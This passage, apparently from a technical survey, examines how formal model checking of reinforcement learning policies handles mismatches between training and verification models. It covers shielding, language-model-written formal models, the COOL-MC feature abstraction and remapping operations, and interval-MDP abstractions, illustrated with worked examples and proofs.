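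Both tools let planning and reinforcement learning researchers use the same benchmarks. To check a PCTL property with Storm, a user would still have to translate the description into a language such as JANI. Translations exist for PPDDL, the probabilistic version of PDDL, but the translator and the environment generator would have to handle details such as invalid actions in the same way.

### Generating the formal model from the environment

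*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) goes in the opposite direction, from the training environment to the formal model. It presents MiniGridSafe, which extends MiniGrid, a popular library of grid worlds, with slippery tiles and moving opponents. The extended library's `write_prism` function generates a PRISM model from the definition of an environment.

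A shield computed from the PRISM model blocks any action whose risk of eventual failure is above a threshold. To use the shield, a program has to find the PRISM state that corresponds to the current observation, so it needs a function that translates in the opposite direction from the state map. Pranger and Könighofer say that MiniGridSafe does not need this function because the environment and the model are "aligned by construction". For other environments, users write it themselves.

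This alignment depends on the translator. The Python environment and the guarded command in the PRISM model must apply the same rule when the agent moves on a slippery tile. Pranger and Könighofer report no separate test of this, but their training runs give some indirect evidence. On a cliff with a slip probability of 0.1, agents with a shield fell into the lava only a few times, while agents without one kept falling in throughout training. A badly wrong translation would probably have caused more falls among the shielded agents, but a small error in a probability could have gone unnoticed.

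The training environment and the PRISM model deliberately treat opponents differently. One opponent in the environment patrols a fixed route, but the PRISM model treats it as an adversary, and the shield is computed for the worst case. If the model allows the patrol route, it over-approximates the opponent's behavior, so an upper limit on the risk in the model also holds in the environment.

The translator can translate MiniGridSafe environments because they consist of a limited set of tiles, opponents and rules, but it can't translate arbitrary Python code. The shield's model checker also stores every state individually, which limits the method to small state spaces.

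Some existing environments contain enough information for a direct conversion. *Gymnasium sampling*, from the documentation of the Python library Stormvogel for probabilistic models, explains that the library can convert Frozen Lake, Cliff Walking and Taxi accurately because it can access their internal state. For arbitrary environments, it can only estimate a model from samples. Stormvogel's *Gymnasium integration* computes the best strategy on a converted lake and then runs it in the original environment. This would probably reveal swapped actions, but a single run provides little evidence about the slip probabilities. A conversion could also omit gym's step limit, which would make the best success probability on the converted lake too high.

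### Formal models written by language models

A language model could, in principle, read any simulator's code and write a formal model of it, but someone would then have to check whether the formal model is correct.

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, created a benchmark for a similar task. It contains eleven pieces of system software, and the language model has to describe each in TLA+, a specification language commonly used for distributed systems. The benchmark tests the result in four ways:

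1. A parser checks the syntax.
2. A model checker runs the model and records which of its actions work without errors.
3. Trace validation compares the model with the code. The code logs what it does, and the model checker tests whether each recorded run is a possible path through the model.
4. The model checker tests whether the model satisfies properties that the real system should have, such as that two threads never hold the same lock.

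The third test needs a correspondence between the language model's variables and actions and those in the code, because their names may differ. Cheng and colleagues have another language model match them, and report that it does this reliably. The language models they tested did well on a spinlock, a simple locking mechanism with 213 lines of code, but had limited success with large systems such as a 2,159-line implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. Newer language models may do better.

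Trace validation would not be enough for a policy check, because it doesn't test probabilities. The Frozen Lake model with the wrong slip probabilities would pass, because every run recorded in the original lake is also possible in the model, but the model would overstate the policy's success.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies language models that write a game's rules as executable code, which a planning program uses to choose moves. To pass verification, the code had to predict every transition in a sample of random games. One game had a tiebreak rule that decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between competent players. Code without the rule could pass if the rule never came up in the sample. A planner with the incomplete rules scored 0.404 per game against one with the true rules, compared with 0.495 when both had the true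 rules.

If a rule comes up in a random game with probability r, the probability that it never comes up in N games is (1 − r)^N. For 100 games, this is about 8% if r = 0.025, and 99% if the rule comes up once in 10,000 games. A trained policy may reach such situations more often than random play does, just as the competent players did.

Aguilar Martín also found an error that a test of transitions cannot detect. In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden information, he withheld the rule about what each player can observe. The resulting code predicted every sampled transition correctly but returned the right observation in only 2% of cases. In a policy check, the same kind of error would give the network wrong inputs even though all the transition probabilities were right.

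Other studies test generated PDDL files by running them. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) samples random action sequences in a generated model and in a reference simulation, then tries each sequence in the other. In its Frozen Lake example, the generated model allows a move into an ice hole that the reference rejects. But the reference is itself a vision-language model that predicts what would happen, so both could make the same mistake. *PDDLCoder* (2026) tests whether plans based on the generated files work in environments built with PDDLGym. It does not claim that the generated and original files are equivalent, and a successful plan tests only the states along its path.

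*Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (2026), a literature review, describes a method in which a language model takes one description in ordinary language and writes a C program, a formal model, and a map from the program's elements to the corresponding elements of the model. According to the review, the map "potentially increases" the chance that the model captures the code correctly. None of these studies tests a probabilistic model against the code of a gym environment, so they don't show how well language models would do at that.

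### The costs of sharing a model

Someone still has to write the formal description. Pranger and Könighofer point out that many reinforcement learning practitioners don't know PRISM, and that leaving out irrelevant details without losing the safety guarantee takes considerable expertise. Generating environments automatically doesn't remove this work. Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, generate many variants of a gym environment for training. In their example, a fire engine crosses a burning forest on a 4×4 grid, and experts have to define the tile types, an initial grid, the permitted changes and the constraints before the tool can produce any variants.

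Taitler and colleagues note that if a project already has a simulator, someone has to reverse-engineer it to get the formal model. For a physics engine or an Atari game, the formal model would usually be much simpler than the simulator. A policy trained on that model would match the verification model, but it might not work in the simulator.

Generated environments can also be slow. Silver and Chitnis measured 7,064 steps per second on a laptop for a block-stacking problem but only 155 for Sokoban. At these speeds, five million training steps, the most that the platelet study could have used, would take about 12 minutes for block stacking and nine hours for Sokoban. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) uses coding agents to rewrite environments as faster programs. It compares the old and new versions with tests of individual properties, interactions and whole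 runs, and transfers policies from one version to the other. A developer could speed up a generated environment this way, but would again have two programs to compare.

Even when training and verification share a model, the user still has to choose what the policy observes. By default, MoGym doesn't give the agent the local variables of any automaton, even if they affect the outcome. The check is still correct, but only for a policy without those variables as inputs.

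A shared model also makes some mistakes harder to find. When people write two models separately, a disagreement between them can reveal an error in one. With a single model, the same error affects both training and verification. If the platelet model underestimated daily demand, for example, the policy would learn to keep too little stock, and Storm would report that the stock rarely runs out. The blood bank could then run short of platelets even though Storm's result was correct for the model.

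## How does abstracting the policy help?

Generating the training environment from the verification model doesn't help a developer who already has a trained policy. That policy was trained on particular inputs, which the state map may not be able to supply exactly. The verification model may lack a feature or use a different range of values, or the finished product may have a cheaper sensor than the one simulated in training. COOL-MC lets the user coarsen one of the policy's inputs and check the policy again. The verification model's transition probabilities stay the same, and only the policy's actions change.

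### Grouping and remapping

The 2022 paper *COOL-MC* defines two operations on states of the form s = (q, i). Here i is the value of the feature to coarsen, such as the taxi's fuel level, and q contains the values of the other features. I is the set of values that i can take.

Feature abstraction divides I into groups. Let K(i) be the group that contains i. In state (q, i), the new policy τ allows every action that the original policy π would take for some value in that group:

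τ(q, i) = {π(q, k) : k ∈ K(i)}.

This is a permissive policy, which allows a set of actions in a state. It leaves some choices open, so it induces an MDP rather than a Markov chain. Storm then computes the lowest and highest probability over all ways of making those choices.

Feature remapping replaces the value before the policy receives it. A function μ sends each value in I to a value in a subset Y, which is usually smaller:

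τ(q, i) = π(q, μ(i)).

The remapped policy still picks one action per state, so it induces a Markov chain and has a single probability.

The names for feature abstraction and remapping are not consistent. In the 2022 paper, "lumping" fuel levels means feature abstraction, but in the later bridge study, "feature lumping" is a remapping. In the *MC PIA* documentation, the option `abstract_features` performs remapping, and `permissive_input` performs feature abstraction. Here, "grouping" always means feature abstraction.

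Permissive policies come from controller design. In *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Dräger, Forejt and colleagues (2015) wanted controllers that would still work if an action became unavailable while the system was running. In one example, a robot has to reach a location in at most five moves on average. One route takes 3.5 moves on average and another takes 5, so the controller can allow both. Dräger and colleagues look for the least restrictive set of allowed actions for which every choice still meets the requirement, and they prove that this problem is NP-hard. COOL-MC has an easier task because it gets the allowed actions from the trained network and only has to check them.

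### A worked example

Suppose a taxi has 3 or 4 units of fuel with equal probability. Its policy refuels with 3 units and drives with 4. Driving succeeds with probability 0.6 with 3 units and probability 1 with 4, and refuelling always leads to success.

Grouping fuel levels 3 and 4 allows both actions at both levels. The worst choice is to drive at fuel level 3, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. The table compares this result with those for the original policy and the two possible remappings.

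| Policy | At fuel 3 | At fuel 4 | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | refuel | drive | 1 |
| Grouping, worst choice | drive | either | 0.8 |
| Grouping, best choice | refuel | either | 1 |
| Remapping, 3 read as 4 | drive | drive | 0.8 |
| Remapping, 4 read as 3 | refuel | refuel | 1 |

A developer can conclude from the range of 0.8 to 1 that the original policy meets a requirement of at least 0.75. A requirement of at least 0.9 stays undecided even though the original policy meets it, because some choices that the permissive policy allows violate it. The permissive policy's MDP over-approximates the original policy's chain, so counterexamples found in the MDP can be spurious.

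### Why grouping gives valid bounds

The original policy's probability always lies between the minimum and the maximum. The proof is short:

1. The group K(i) contains i itself, so τ(q, i) contains π(q, i). The original action is therefore among the allowed actions in every state.
2. The induced MDP keeps the verification model's transition probabilities for every allowed action. Someone who always chose π(q, i) would get exactly the chain that π induces.
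3. The minimum and the maximum range over all ways of choosing allowed actions, and π is one of them. For any path property ψ, this gives

min P(ψ) ≤ P^π(ψ) ≤ max P(ψ).

In step 1, if the network picks an unavailable action, the allowed set must also include the action that COOL-MC substitutes for it. A tool that only deleted unavailable actions from the set could remove the network's choice without adding the substitute, and the original policy's probability could then fall outside the range.

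The proof requires only a set of values around i that includes i, so the groups can overlap. An engineer who expects bridge inspectors to be wrong by at most one point could therefore allow every action that the policy would take at i − 1, i or i + 1, and the bounds would still hold. The 2022 definition itself covers only groups that don't overlap.

Valid bounds can still be too wide to be useful. The permissive policy allows every action the network chooses for any combination of q and k with k in the group, including combinations that never occur, such as a full tank ten moves from the gas station. The network may choose poor actions for these combinations because it never trained on them. In the extreme case, the permissive policy allows every action everywhere, and its range is the same as the range over all possible policies, which Storm could have computed without the network.

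Grouping also makes the model to be checked larger. In the bridge study, the chain for the original policy had 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, while the full MDP had 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The MDP for a permissive policy would be between the two in size, depending on how many actions the groups allow.

### Why remapping gives no bounds

A remapped policy is a different policy. Wherever π(q, μ(i)) differs from π(q, i), the verification model follows different transitions, and the probability of success can rise or fall. In the taxi example, that probability falls to 0.8 if the taxi reads 3 as 4.

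Checking every remapping doesn't produce bounds either. Suppose refuelling at fuel 4 succeeds only with probability 0.7, because the detour makes the taxi late, and the other numbers stay the same. The original policy still scores 1. Reading 3 as 4 gives 0.8, and reading 4 as 3 gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. Grouping gives a range of 0.65 to 1, with the minimum reached by driving at fuel 3 and refuelling at fuel 4.

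If μ(i) is always in the same group as i, the remapped policy takes only actions that the grouping allows, so its probability lies in the range the grouping gives. One permissive check therefore covers every remapping that stays within the groups.

In the platelet case study, *COOL-MC*, removing an input from the network raised the probability of running out of stock in some cases and lowered it in others. Gross removed one input at a time, which has the same effect as remapping all its values to 0. The original policy ran out of stock within 200 steps with probability 2.9%. Removing the input for the freshest platelets raised this probability by 1,048%, to about 33%, and removing the input for the next freshest raised it by 883%, to about 29%. Removing the day of the week or either of the two oldest age classes lowered the original probability by up to 30%.

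The direction of the effect can also be hard to predict. When the policy always saw an empty shelf of fresh platelets, it ran out more often, even though it should order more and so run out less often. The substitution rule may explain this, because an order that exceeds the store's capacity is unavailable and would normally be replaced by ordering nothing. The same change lowered the probability of a full store by 3%, which fits this explanation, but Gross doesn't report how often the rule applied.

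Gross and Spieker (2024) used the same method on several benchmarks in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*. When they removed the agent's x-coordinate in the collision avoidance benchmark, the probability of avoiding a collision for 100 steps fell from 0.68 to 0.25. When they removed the passenger's x-coordinate in the taxi benchmark, the taxi still finished two jobs with probability 1.

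### The taxi experiments

The 2022 paper *COOL-MC* demonstrates both operations on two taxi policies. Gross and colleagues trained one for 37,000 episodes and the other for 60,000, each with a ten-unit fuel tank. They measured the probability of running out of fuel on the road and the probability of finishing two jobs.

They first changed the tank size in the verification model without changing the policies, to see how the policies would perform in cars with other tanks. Next, they kept the original tank and remapped the fuel level given to the policy. With an abstract level of 6, for example, the policy receives 6 as its input for every level from 6 to 10. Finally, they fixed one remapping and varied the real tank size. Their motive was cost, since a manufacturer might want to install a single policy with a "virtual" tank size in different cars.

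Both probabilities matter in these experiments. A taxi that reads a full tank as 6 should be more careful about fuel, but it may be too careful. If the policy heads for the gas station whenever it reads 6, the taxi could turn back each time it leaves. It would then never run out of fuel or finish a job, and checking only the fuel property would give it a perfect score.

For grouping, Gross and colleagues imagined a car without an exact fuel sensor. They varied the lowest level in the group and always included every level above it. A starting level of 8 groups 8, 9 and 10, so in any state with one of these levels the permissive policy allows whatever the network would do at 8, at 9 or at 10. *MC PIA* gives the commands for a wider group, from 4 to 10. The user runs the check twice, once for the minimum and once for the maximum:

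`--prop="Pmin=? [F \"empty\"]" --permissive_input="fuel<>=[4;10]"`

`--prop="Pmax=? [F \"empty\"]" --permissive_input="fuel<>=[4;10]"`

Gross and colleagues found that the range between the minimum and maximum probabilities was narrower for higher starting levels. By definition, the range never widens as the starting level rises, because each group is part of every group with a lower starting level. For example, any action allowed by the group from 8 to 10 is also allowed by the group from 4 to 10. With a starting level of 10, the group has one member, so the minimum and maximum both equal the original policy's probability.

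A developer can use this to choose a sensor by lowering the starting level from 10 until the maximum probability of running out of fuel exceeds the permitted risk. The last level before that gives the coarsest reading of a nearly full tank for which the check still proves the requirement.

### The bridge-maintenance study

The bridge case study, *COOL-MC*, tests whether the policy needs exact inspection ratings. Gross replaced the condition of bridge 1 with one of three values before the network received it:

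| True condition of bridge 1 | Value the network receives |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | 2 |
| 4–6 | 5 |
| 7–9 | 7 |

Under the abstracted policy, the probability that any bridge fails within the 20-year plan was 0.03542, compared with 0.03547 under the original policy. Gross concludes that a rough assessment of bridge 1 in three categories is enough for this policy.

This operation is a remapping, since the network still picks one action per state. The result therefore applies only to these three substitute values. If the network had received 3, 6 and 9, the failure probability might have been different. Grouping 0–3, 4–6 and 7–9 would have given a range of failure probabilities that covers both remappings, the original policy, and an inspector whose ratings vary unpredictably within a category. If the top of that range had also been close to 3.5%, the case for rough ratings would be much stronger.

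Gross also suggests shrinking the model's ten-point scale to three or five levels, which would speed up training and verification. The experiment doesn't test this, because the verification model kept all ten conditions and only the network's input for one bridge became coarser. Merging conditions in the model would also change how the bridges deteriorate in it, so it would abstract the environment.

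Gross also used remapping to find out what the policy had learned about time. He fixed the input for the year of the budget cycle at each of its four values in turn and computed the probability that the budget ever runs out.

| Year of the cycle that the network receives | Probability of an empty budget | States in the chain | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ | 27,033 | 57 |
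| Always 0 | 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 18,218 | 1,788 |
| Always 1 | 1.49 × 10⁻⁶ | 19,355 | 1,842 |
| Always 2 | 4.89 × 10⁻⁶ | 24,786 | 2,187 |
| Always 3 | 4.16 × 10⁻⁷ | 27,210 | 2,540 |

The policy spends most cautiously when the input is 0, as if a full cycle lay ahead. It is nearly as cautious at 3, so it doesn't seem to have learned to use up money that is about to expire. All five probabilities are close to Storm's default precision of 10⁻⁶, so the exact ratios between them may be unreliable. The remapped checks took more than 30 times as long as the original, although the chains were mostly smaller, probably because each state had to be translated before the query.

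The earlier experiment with the altered year of the plan was also a remapping. So within one study, remapping slightly lowered the failure probability in one case and doubled it in another.

### Which mismatches each operation repairs

| Mismatch | Grouping | Remapping |
|---|---|---|
| The product has a coarser sensor than the simulator | Gives a range for any reading within the right group | Gives the probability for one fixed reading per group |
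| The feature has a different range of values | Doesn't help, because the policy still has to answer for unfamiliar values | Replaces unfamiliar values with familiar ones |
| The verification model lacks the feature | Gives a range, which is valid under a condition | Fills the gap with a constant |

For a coarser sensor, the choice between remapping and the permissive policy depends on how the sensor behaves. If it always reports 6 for any level from 6 to 10, remapping gives the right answer for the policy with that sensor. If it may report any level in the group, perhaps a different one each time, the permissive policy covers it because it allows the action that follows from each possible report. The platelet study proposes, but doesn't carry out, a similar test for a blood bank that counts its stock less precisely.

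If a variable has a different range in the verification model than in training, its values need to be remapped before they reach the policy. Suppose the taxi's tank holds 12 units in the verification model but held 10 in training. A neural network would return an action at levels 11 and 12 even though it wasn't trained on those levels, and a policy stored as a table would have no entry for them. Mapping 11 and 12 to 10 avoids both problems. If the tank is smaller, the developer has to decide whether the input means units of fuel or how full the tank is. A full tank of 6 units could be passed to the policy as 6, or as 10, the value that meant "full" in training. Passing 10 would lead the policy to plan trips that the taxi can't complete.

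The rule for choosing the replacement value also matters. In *MC PIA*, a user can list a few values, such as 0, 2 and 10, and COOL-MC replaces every other value with the nearest one on the list, so a fuel level of 7 becomes 10. Overstating the fuel level is more dangerous than understating it, so a mapping file with explicit replacements is safer here.

In each case, the deployed system has to apply the same remapping as the check, because remapping changes the state map.

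#### When the verification model lacks a feature

A state map can fill in a missing feature with a constant, which amounts to a remapping of all its values to one. The result is then correct for a policy that always receives the constant. Grouping offers an alternative that covers every value. If the training environment has states (q, i) but the verification model has only q, let the permissive policy allow

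θ(q) = {π(q, i) : i ∈ I}.

The 2022 definition assumes that i is part of the verification model's state, so it doesn't cover this case directly. In principle, a user could add the feature to the PRISM model as a variable that never changes and put all its values in one group.

The bounds from θ apply to the training environment only under a condition, which is an inference from the definitions and not a result from the 2022 paper. The feature must not affect the modelled dynamics. More exactly, for every state (q, i) that the policy reaches in the training environment, and for its action a = π(q, i), the probability of moving to each q′ must be the same as in the verification model:

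Σ T((q, i), a, (q′, i′)) = Tr(q, a, q′),

where T(s, a, s′) is the training environment's probability of moving from s to s′ and the sum runs over all values i′. The starting probabilities of q must also agree, and the labels must depend on q alone. The feature itself may change in any way.

At each step, the simulator is in some state (q, i) and the policy takes the action π(q, i), which θ(q) allows. By the condition, the next q′ has the same distribution as in the verification model, whatever i is. If we ignore i, each run of the simulator is therefore a run of the permissive policy's MDP under some rule for choosing allowed actions.

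That rule may depend on the past, since i can carry information about earlier steps, and it may look random to someone who can't see i. This doesn't widen the range for reachability. Dräger and colleagues point out that if a rule that uses the history can violate such a property, so can a rule that uses only the current state. For a property with a step limit, the minimum and maximum have to allow a different choice at each step. The usual calculation, which works backwards from the last step, allows this.

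The earlier sepsis example, in which the network picks a0 by day and a1 at night, satisfies the condition because the time of day doesn't affect patients. Grouping day and night allows both actions in the start state and gives a range of 0.32 to 0.86, which contains the simulator's value of 0.59.

Now suppose that a1 always leads to death at night, and that four in five patients arrive at night. The survival probability in the simulator is 0.2 × 0.86 = 0.17, which is below the lower bound of 0.32. The time of day now affects the outcome, so the condition fails.

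A developer can make the bounds valid again by including the effect in the verification model. In the start state, a1 would get a second option that leads straight to death, and Storm would consider every way of choosing between the two options. The range would then be 0 to 0.86, which is valid, but the developer can learn very little from it.

The same test applies when the verification model leaves out history that the policy takes as input, such as the obstacles' previous positions in the earlier collision avoidance example. If the obstacles move at random from their current positions, their previous positions don't affect the next step, and grouping gives valid bounds. If they tend to keep moving in the same direction, the next step depends on where they were before, and the bounds may be invalid.

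Grouping also takes a lot of computation when several features are missing, because COOL-MC queries the network for each combination of their values. Four missing features with ten values each would require 10,000 queries per state. For a continuous feature, a tool would have to work out which actions the network can choose over a whole interval, as Bacci and Parker do with a form of linear programming.

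### What neither operation changes

Both operations change only which actions the policy takes or may take, and neither relates the dynamics of the two models. The bounds from grouping therefore apply to the original policy in the verification model.

In the original taxi example, suppose driving at fuel 4 succeeds only half the time in the training environment. The policy then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 there, which is below the range of 0.8 to 1. Larger groups wouldn't fix this, because no choice between driving and refuelling scores less than 0.8 in the verification model.

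In the bridge study, Gross acknowledges that the guarantees apply only to the modelled MDP. He argues that the faults he found, such as the neglect of maintenance near the end of the plan, are properties of the policy and may carry over to similar environments. This is plausible for the network's response to a given input. If it chooses less maintenance for a certain state in year 18, it will do so in any environment that supplies the same input. But how much the failure probability rises also depends on how fast the bridges deteriorate, and the study's deterioration rates are largely artificial.

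## How does abstracting the environment help?

Grouping and remapping don't change the verification model's hand-written transition probabilities. A developer can instead derive the verification model from the training environment. The developer divides the environment's states into a finite number of sets, makes each set one state of the verification model (an abstract state), and works out how the system can move between sets. Each environment state then corresponds to the set that contains it, but this doesn't determine the transition probabilities, because states in the same set can have different probabilities of moving to another set.

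### Why a single probability is not enough

Suppose a robot never falls on dry floor and falls with probability 0.2 per step on wet floor, and a verification model merges the two into one state. In the training data, 90% of steps are on dry floor, so the robot falls in 2% of all steps, and 0.02 seems like the right fall probability for the merged state. A new policy then takes a shortcut through the wet area and spends 95% of its steps there, so it falls with probability 0.19 per step. If the fall probability must be at most 0.05 per step, the new policy meets this requirement in the verification model but violates it in the environment.

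More data would not reveal the problem, because the estimate of 0.02 is right only for the policy that produced the data. Increasing the number of recorded steps from 10,000 to a million would just reduce the margin of error from about 0.003 to about 0.0003.

Merging can also destroy the Markov property. Suppose each robot always stays on the same kind of floor, and one robot in ten is on wet floor. In the merged model, a robot falls within 100 steps with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. In the environment, the robots on wet floor almost certainly fall and the others never do, so the true probability is 10%. A robot that has gone 20 steps without falling is almost certainly on dry floor, so its past helps to predict its next step, which a Markov chain on the merged states can't represent.

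The bridge study's proposal to shrink the ten-point condition scale has the same difficulty. If a bridge loses at most one point a year, one in condition 6 can't drop out of the category 4–6 next year, but one in condition 4 can. The risk of dropping out therefore depends on how long the bridge has been in the category. In ICU-Sepsis, Choudhary and colleagues estimated each cluster's transition probabilities from patients who reached it under clinicians' treatment. A policy that treats patients differently could bring a different mix of patients into the same cluster, and the estimated probabilities might not apply to them.

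Merging is harmless if the sets are the classes of a bisimulation. Otherwise, the merged floor can be safely described by an interval from 0 to 0.2, which holds for any mix of dry and wet steps. But over 100 steps, the probability of a fall can be anything from 0 to almost 1, a range that contains the true 10% but is too wide to be useful to the developer. Most of the work in abstracting an environment goes into keeping such intervals narrow.

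### Calculating with intervals

In an interval MDP, each transition has a lower and an upper limit on its probability instead of a single value. A model checker considers every available option in each state and, for each option, every set of probabilities within the limits that adds up to 1.

To find the worst case for one step, the checker gives each successor its lower limit and then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous successor. For the best case, it starts with the safest. The following example has three successors:

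| Successor | Probability of failing from there | Limits | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The lower limits add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 of the probability to distribute. The probability of failure is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 in the worst case and 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.19 in the best. Repeating this calculation backwards from the last step gives limits for any fixed number of steps.

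### Bounding a trained network

The 2022 paper by Bacci and Parker builds an interval MDP for a neural network that has already finished training. The environment is deterministic and its equations are known, so a function E gives the next state E(s, a) for each state s and action a. The randomness comes from the policy, which assigns a probability to each action. The construction has four steps:

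1. For each abstract state and action, compute an abstract state that contains E(s, a) for every concrete state s in the original one. This is the environment abstraction.
2. Compute a lower and an upper limit on the probability with which the network picks each action anywhere in the abstract state. This is the policy abstraction.
3. If the limits are too far apart, split the abstract state into parts and repeat the first two steps for each part.
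4. Make each part one option in the interval MDP. The limits for moving to a given successor are the sums of the limits for all actions that lead there.

The second step is to analyse the network itself. Bacci and Parker's networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with 0. An optimisation program can represent such a network exactly, with one yes-or-no variable per unit for whether its value is positive. The program finds the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action. An action's probability is highest when its own score is at its highest and the other actions' scores are at their lowest. For example, if one action's score is between 1 and 2 and the only other action's score is between 0 and 1, the first action's probability is between 0.5 and 0.88.

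Splitting an abstract state helps because a large one can combine action probabilities and crash risks that never occur together. Suppose a car follows another, and one abstract state contains both short and long gaps. At short gaps, the network accelerates with a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, and the crash risk is at most 0.5 if the car accelerates and 0.1 if it brakes. At long gaps, the network accelerates with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, and the crash risk is at most 0.1 for either action. Without a split, the checker has to combine the highest probability of accelerating at long gaps with the highest crash risks at short gaps, which gives 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.38. With a split, the worst case is the short gap, at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22.

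#### Why the result is an upper bound

Write p_k(s) for the true probability of failing within k steps from s, and m_k(ŝ) for the highest probability in the interval MDP from an abstract state ŝ that contains s. The claim is that p_k(s) ≤ m_k(ŝ). It holds for k = 0, because an abstract state counts as a failure if any state in it does. For larger k, the argument goes from k − 1 to k:

- If s is not a failure, p_k(s) is the average of p_{k−1}(E(s, a)) over the actions a, weighted by the network's probabilities in s.
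- Each next state E(s, a) lies in the abstract state that the environment abstraction gives for a, so its risk is at most the m_{k−1} of that abstract state.
- The network's probabilities in s lie within the limits for the part that contains s. The checker has therefore considered exactly these probabilities, and its maximum can't be lower than the average they produce.

The paper's proof uses the upper limit for every transition at once, and these limits can add up to more than 1. Using the network's actual probabilities, as above, avoids this problem.

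#### Results on three benchmarks

Bacci and Parker tested the method on a paddle that has to keep a ball bouncing, a car that must not hit the one in front, and a pendulum that has to stay upright. They varied the shape of the abstract states. They could also reuse an existing abstract state when a new one lay entirely inside it, which saves time but makes the abstraction coarser. The table shows some of their results.

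| Benchmark | Steps | Shape | Reuse | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, few starting states | 20 | rectangles | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | rectangles | yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | rectangles | no | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball, many starting states | 20 | octagons | yes | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control, wide limits | 7 | rectangles | yes | 0.62 | 29 |
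| Cruise control, narrow limits | 7 | octagons | no | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The two cruise control rows seem to describe the same policy. If so, its true crash probability within seven steps is at most 0.031, and the bound of 0.62 is at least 20 times the true value. A developer who saw only the higher bound might well reject a good policy.

The numbers of steps are small, typically the largest that the method could handle within three hours. An earlier paper by Bacci and Parker, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), has a similar limit. They checked policies that always pick the same action in a given state, but each action had a 0.2 probability of wrongly being carried out twice. For such a policy, they could split each abstract state until the network picked a single action in each part, so an ordinary MDP was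 enough. They checked seven steps of a pendulum, with up to about 225,000 abstract states, and seven steps of a cart balancing a pole. Training episodes could last up to 1,000 steps.

In both papers, the bound applies to the training environment only if the simulator computes the same function E. The developer can check this by comparing two short formulas, which is easier than showing that two separately designed models correspond.

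### Training on abstract states

A network usually receives exact positions and speeds, so it may act differently in two states that the checker treats as one. In *Learning on Abstract Domains*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) prevent this during training by dividing the state space into small boxes and giving the network the limits of the current box instead of the exact state. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, a car at position 0.19 with velocity 0.01 might be in the box with positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. The network receives the same four numbers for every state in this box, so it picks the same action for all of them.

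The checker uses the same boxes and queries the network once per box, so it doesn't need to analyze the network's units. The state map is also straightforward because the policy takes the abstract state as its input. The simulator still updates the exact state, and a deployed system would have to look up the box before every decision.

To find the transitions from a box, Jin and colleagues apply the network's action to the whole box, enclose all the resulting states in a new box, and add a transition to every abstract state that the new box overlaps. The transitions have no probabilities. A property counts as proved only if it holds on every path, including paths that the real system cannot follow.

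The method also has a simple way to handle errors in the equations. The user can state a margin by which each variable's next value may differ from the calculated one, and the checker widens the box of successors by that amount. If the simulator and the equations never differ by more than the margin in any step, the proof covers the simulator too. The margin makes the check more expensive:

| Task and property | Error margin | Abstract states | Time | Result |
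|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum stays within 90 degrees | none | 1,100 | 2 seconds | proved |
| Pendulum stays within 90 degrees | 0.1 in angular velocity | 10,000 | 16 seconds | proved |
| Mountain Car reaches the goal | none | 1.3 million | 19 minutes | proved |
| Mountain Car reaches the goal | 0.0001 in position | 3.9 million | 62 minutes | proved |
| Cartpole stays upright and on the track | none | 10 million | 4 hours | incomplete |
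| Four cars never collide | none | 10 million | 6 hours | incomplete |

In the last two cases, the search stopped at a preset limit of ten million abstract states. The paper marks the properties as verified on the states the search covered, but there could be a violation among the states it didn't reach.

The proofs also apply only to the starting states that were checked. Jin and colleagues describe the pendulum task as starting from a random position, but they checked only starting angles between 0 and 0.01 radians. A pendulum that starts hanging down violates the 90-degree limit immediately. For Mountain Car, they checked starting positions from −0.5001 to −0.5, with the car at rest.

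Labels are easy to get wrong, as one formula in the paper shows. In the main text, the cart's position must stay within π/15 and the pole's angle within 2.4. The appendix gives the limits the other way round, which is clearly what the task requires. If the checker had used the main text's version, it would have tested a different property from the one the simulator uses to end an episode.

The pendulum policies performed about equally well with coarse and fine boxes, but in Mountain Car and Cartpole, finer boxes gave higher rewards. Finer boxes also give the checker more abstract states to explore.

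### Refining the abstraction after a counterexample

Boxes can make a correct policy fail the check. Jin, Tian and colleagues, in *Trainify* (2022), use Mountain Car as an example. Position p and velocity v change according to

p′ = p + v and v′ = v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p),

where 0.001 is the effect of pushing to the right. From the box with p between 0 and 0.2 and v between 0 and 0.02, the next position is between 0 and 0.22 and the next velocity between −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper prints −0.0035 to 0.0165 for the velocity, which would leave out some real successors.)

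These ranges overlap the original box, so the abstract model has a transition from the box to itself. The car can therefore stay in the box forever in the abstract model, which violates the property "the car eventually reaches the hilltop". The real car can't stay there, because gravity is stronger than the push everywhere in the box. Its velocity falls by at least 0.00106 per step, so it must leave the box within 19 steps. The counterexample is spurious and appears because the abstract model doesn't record where in the box the car is.

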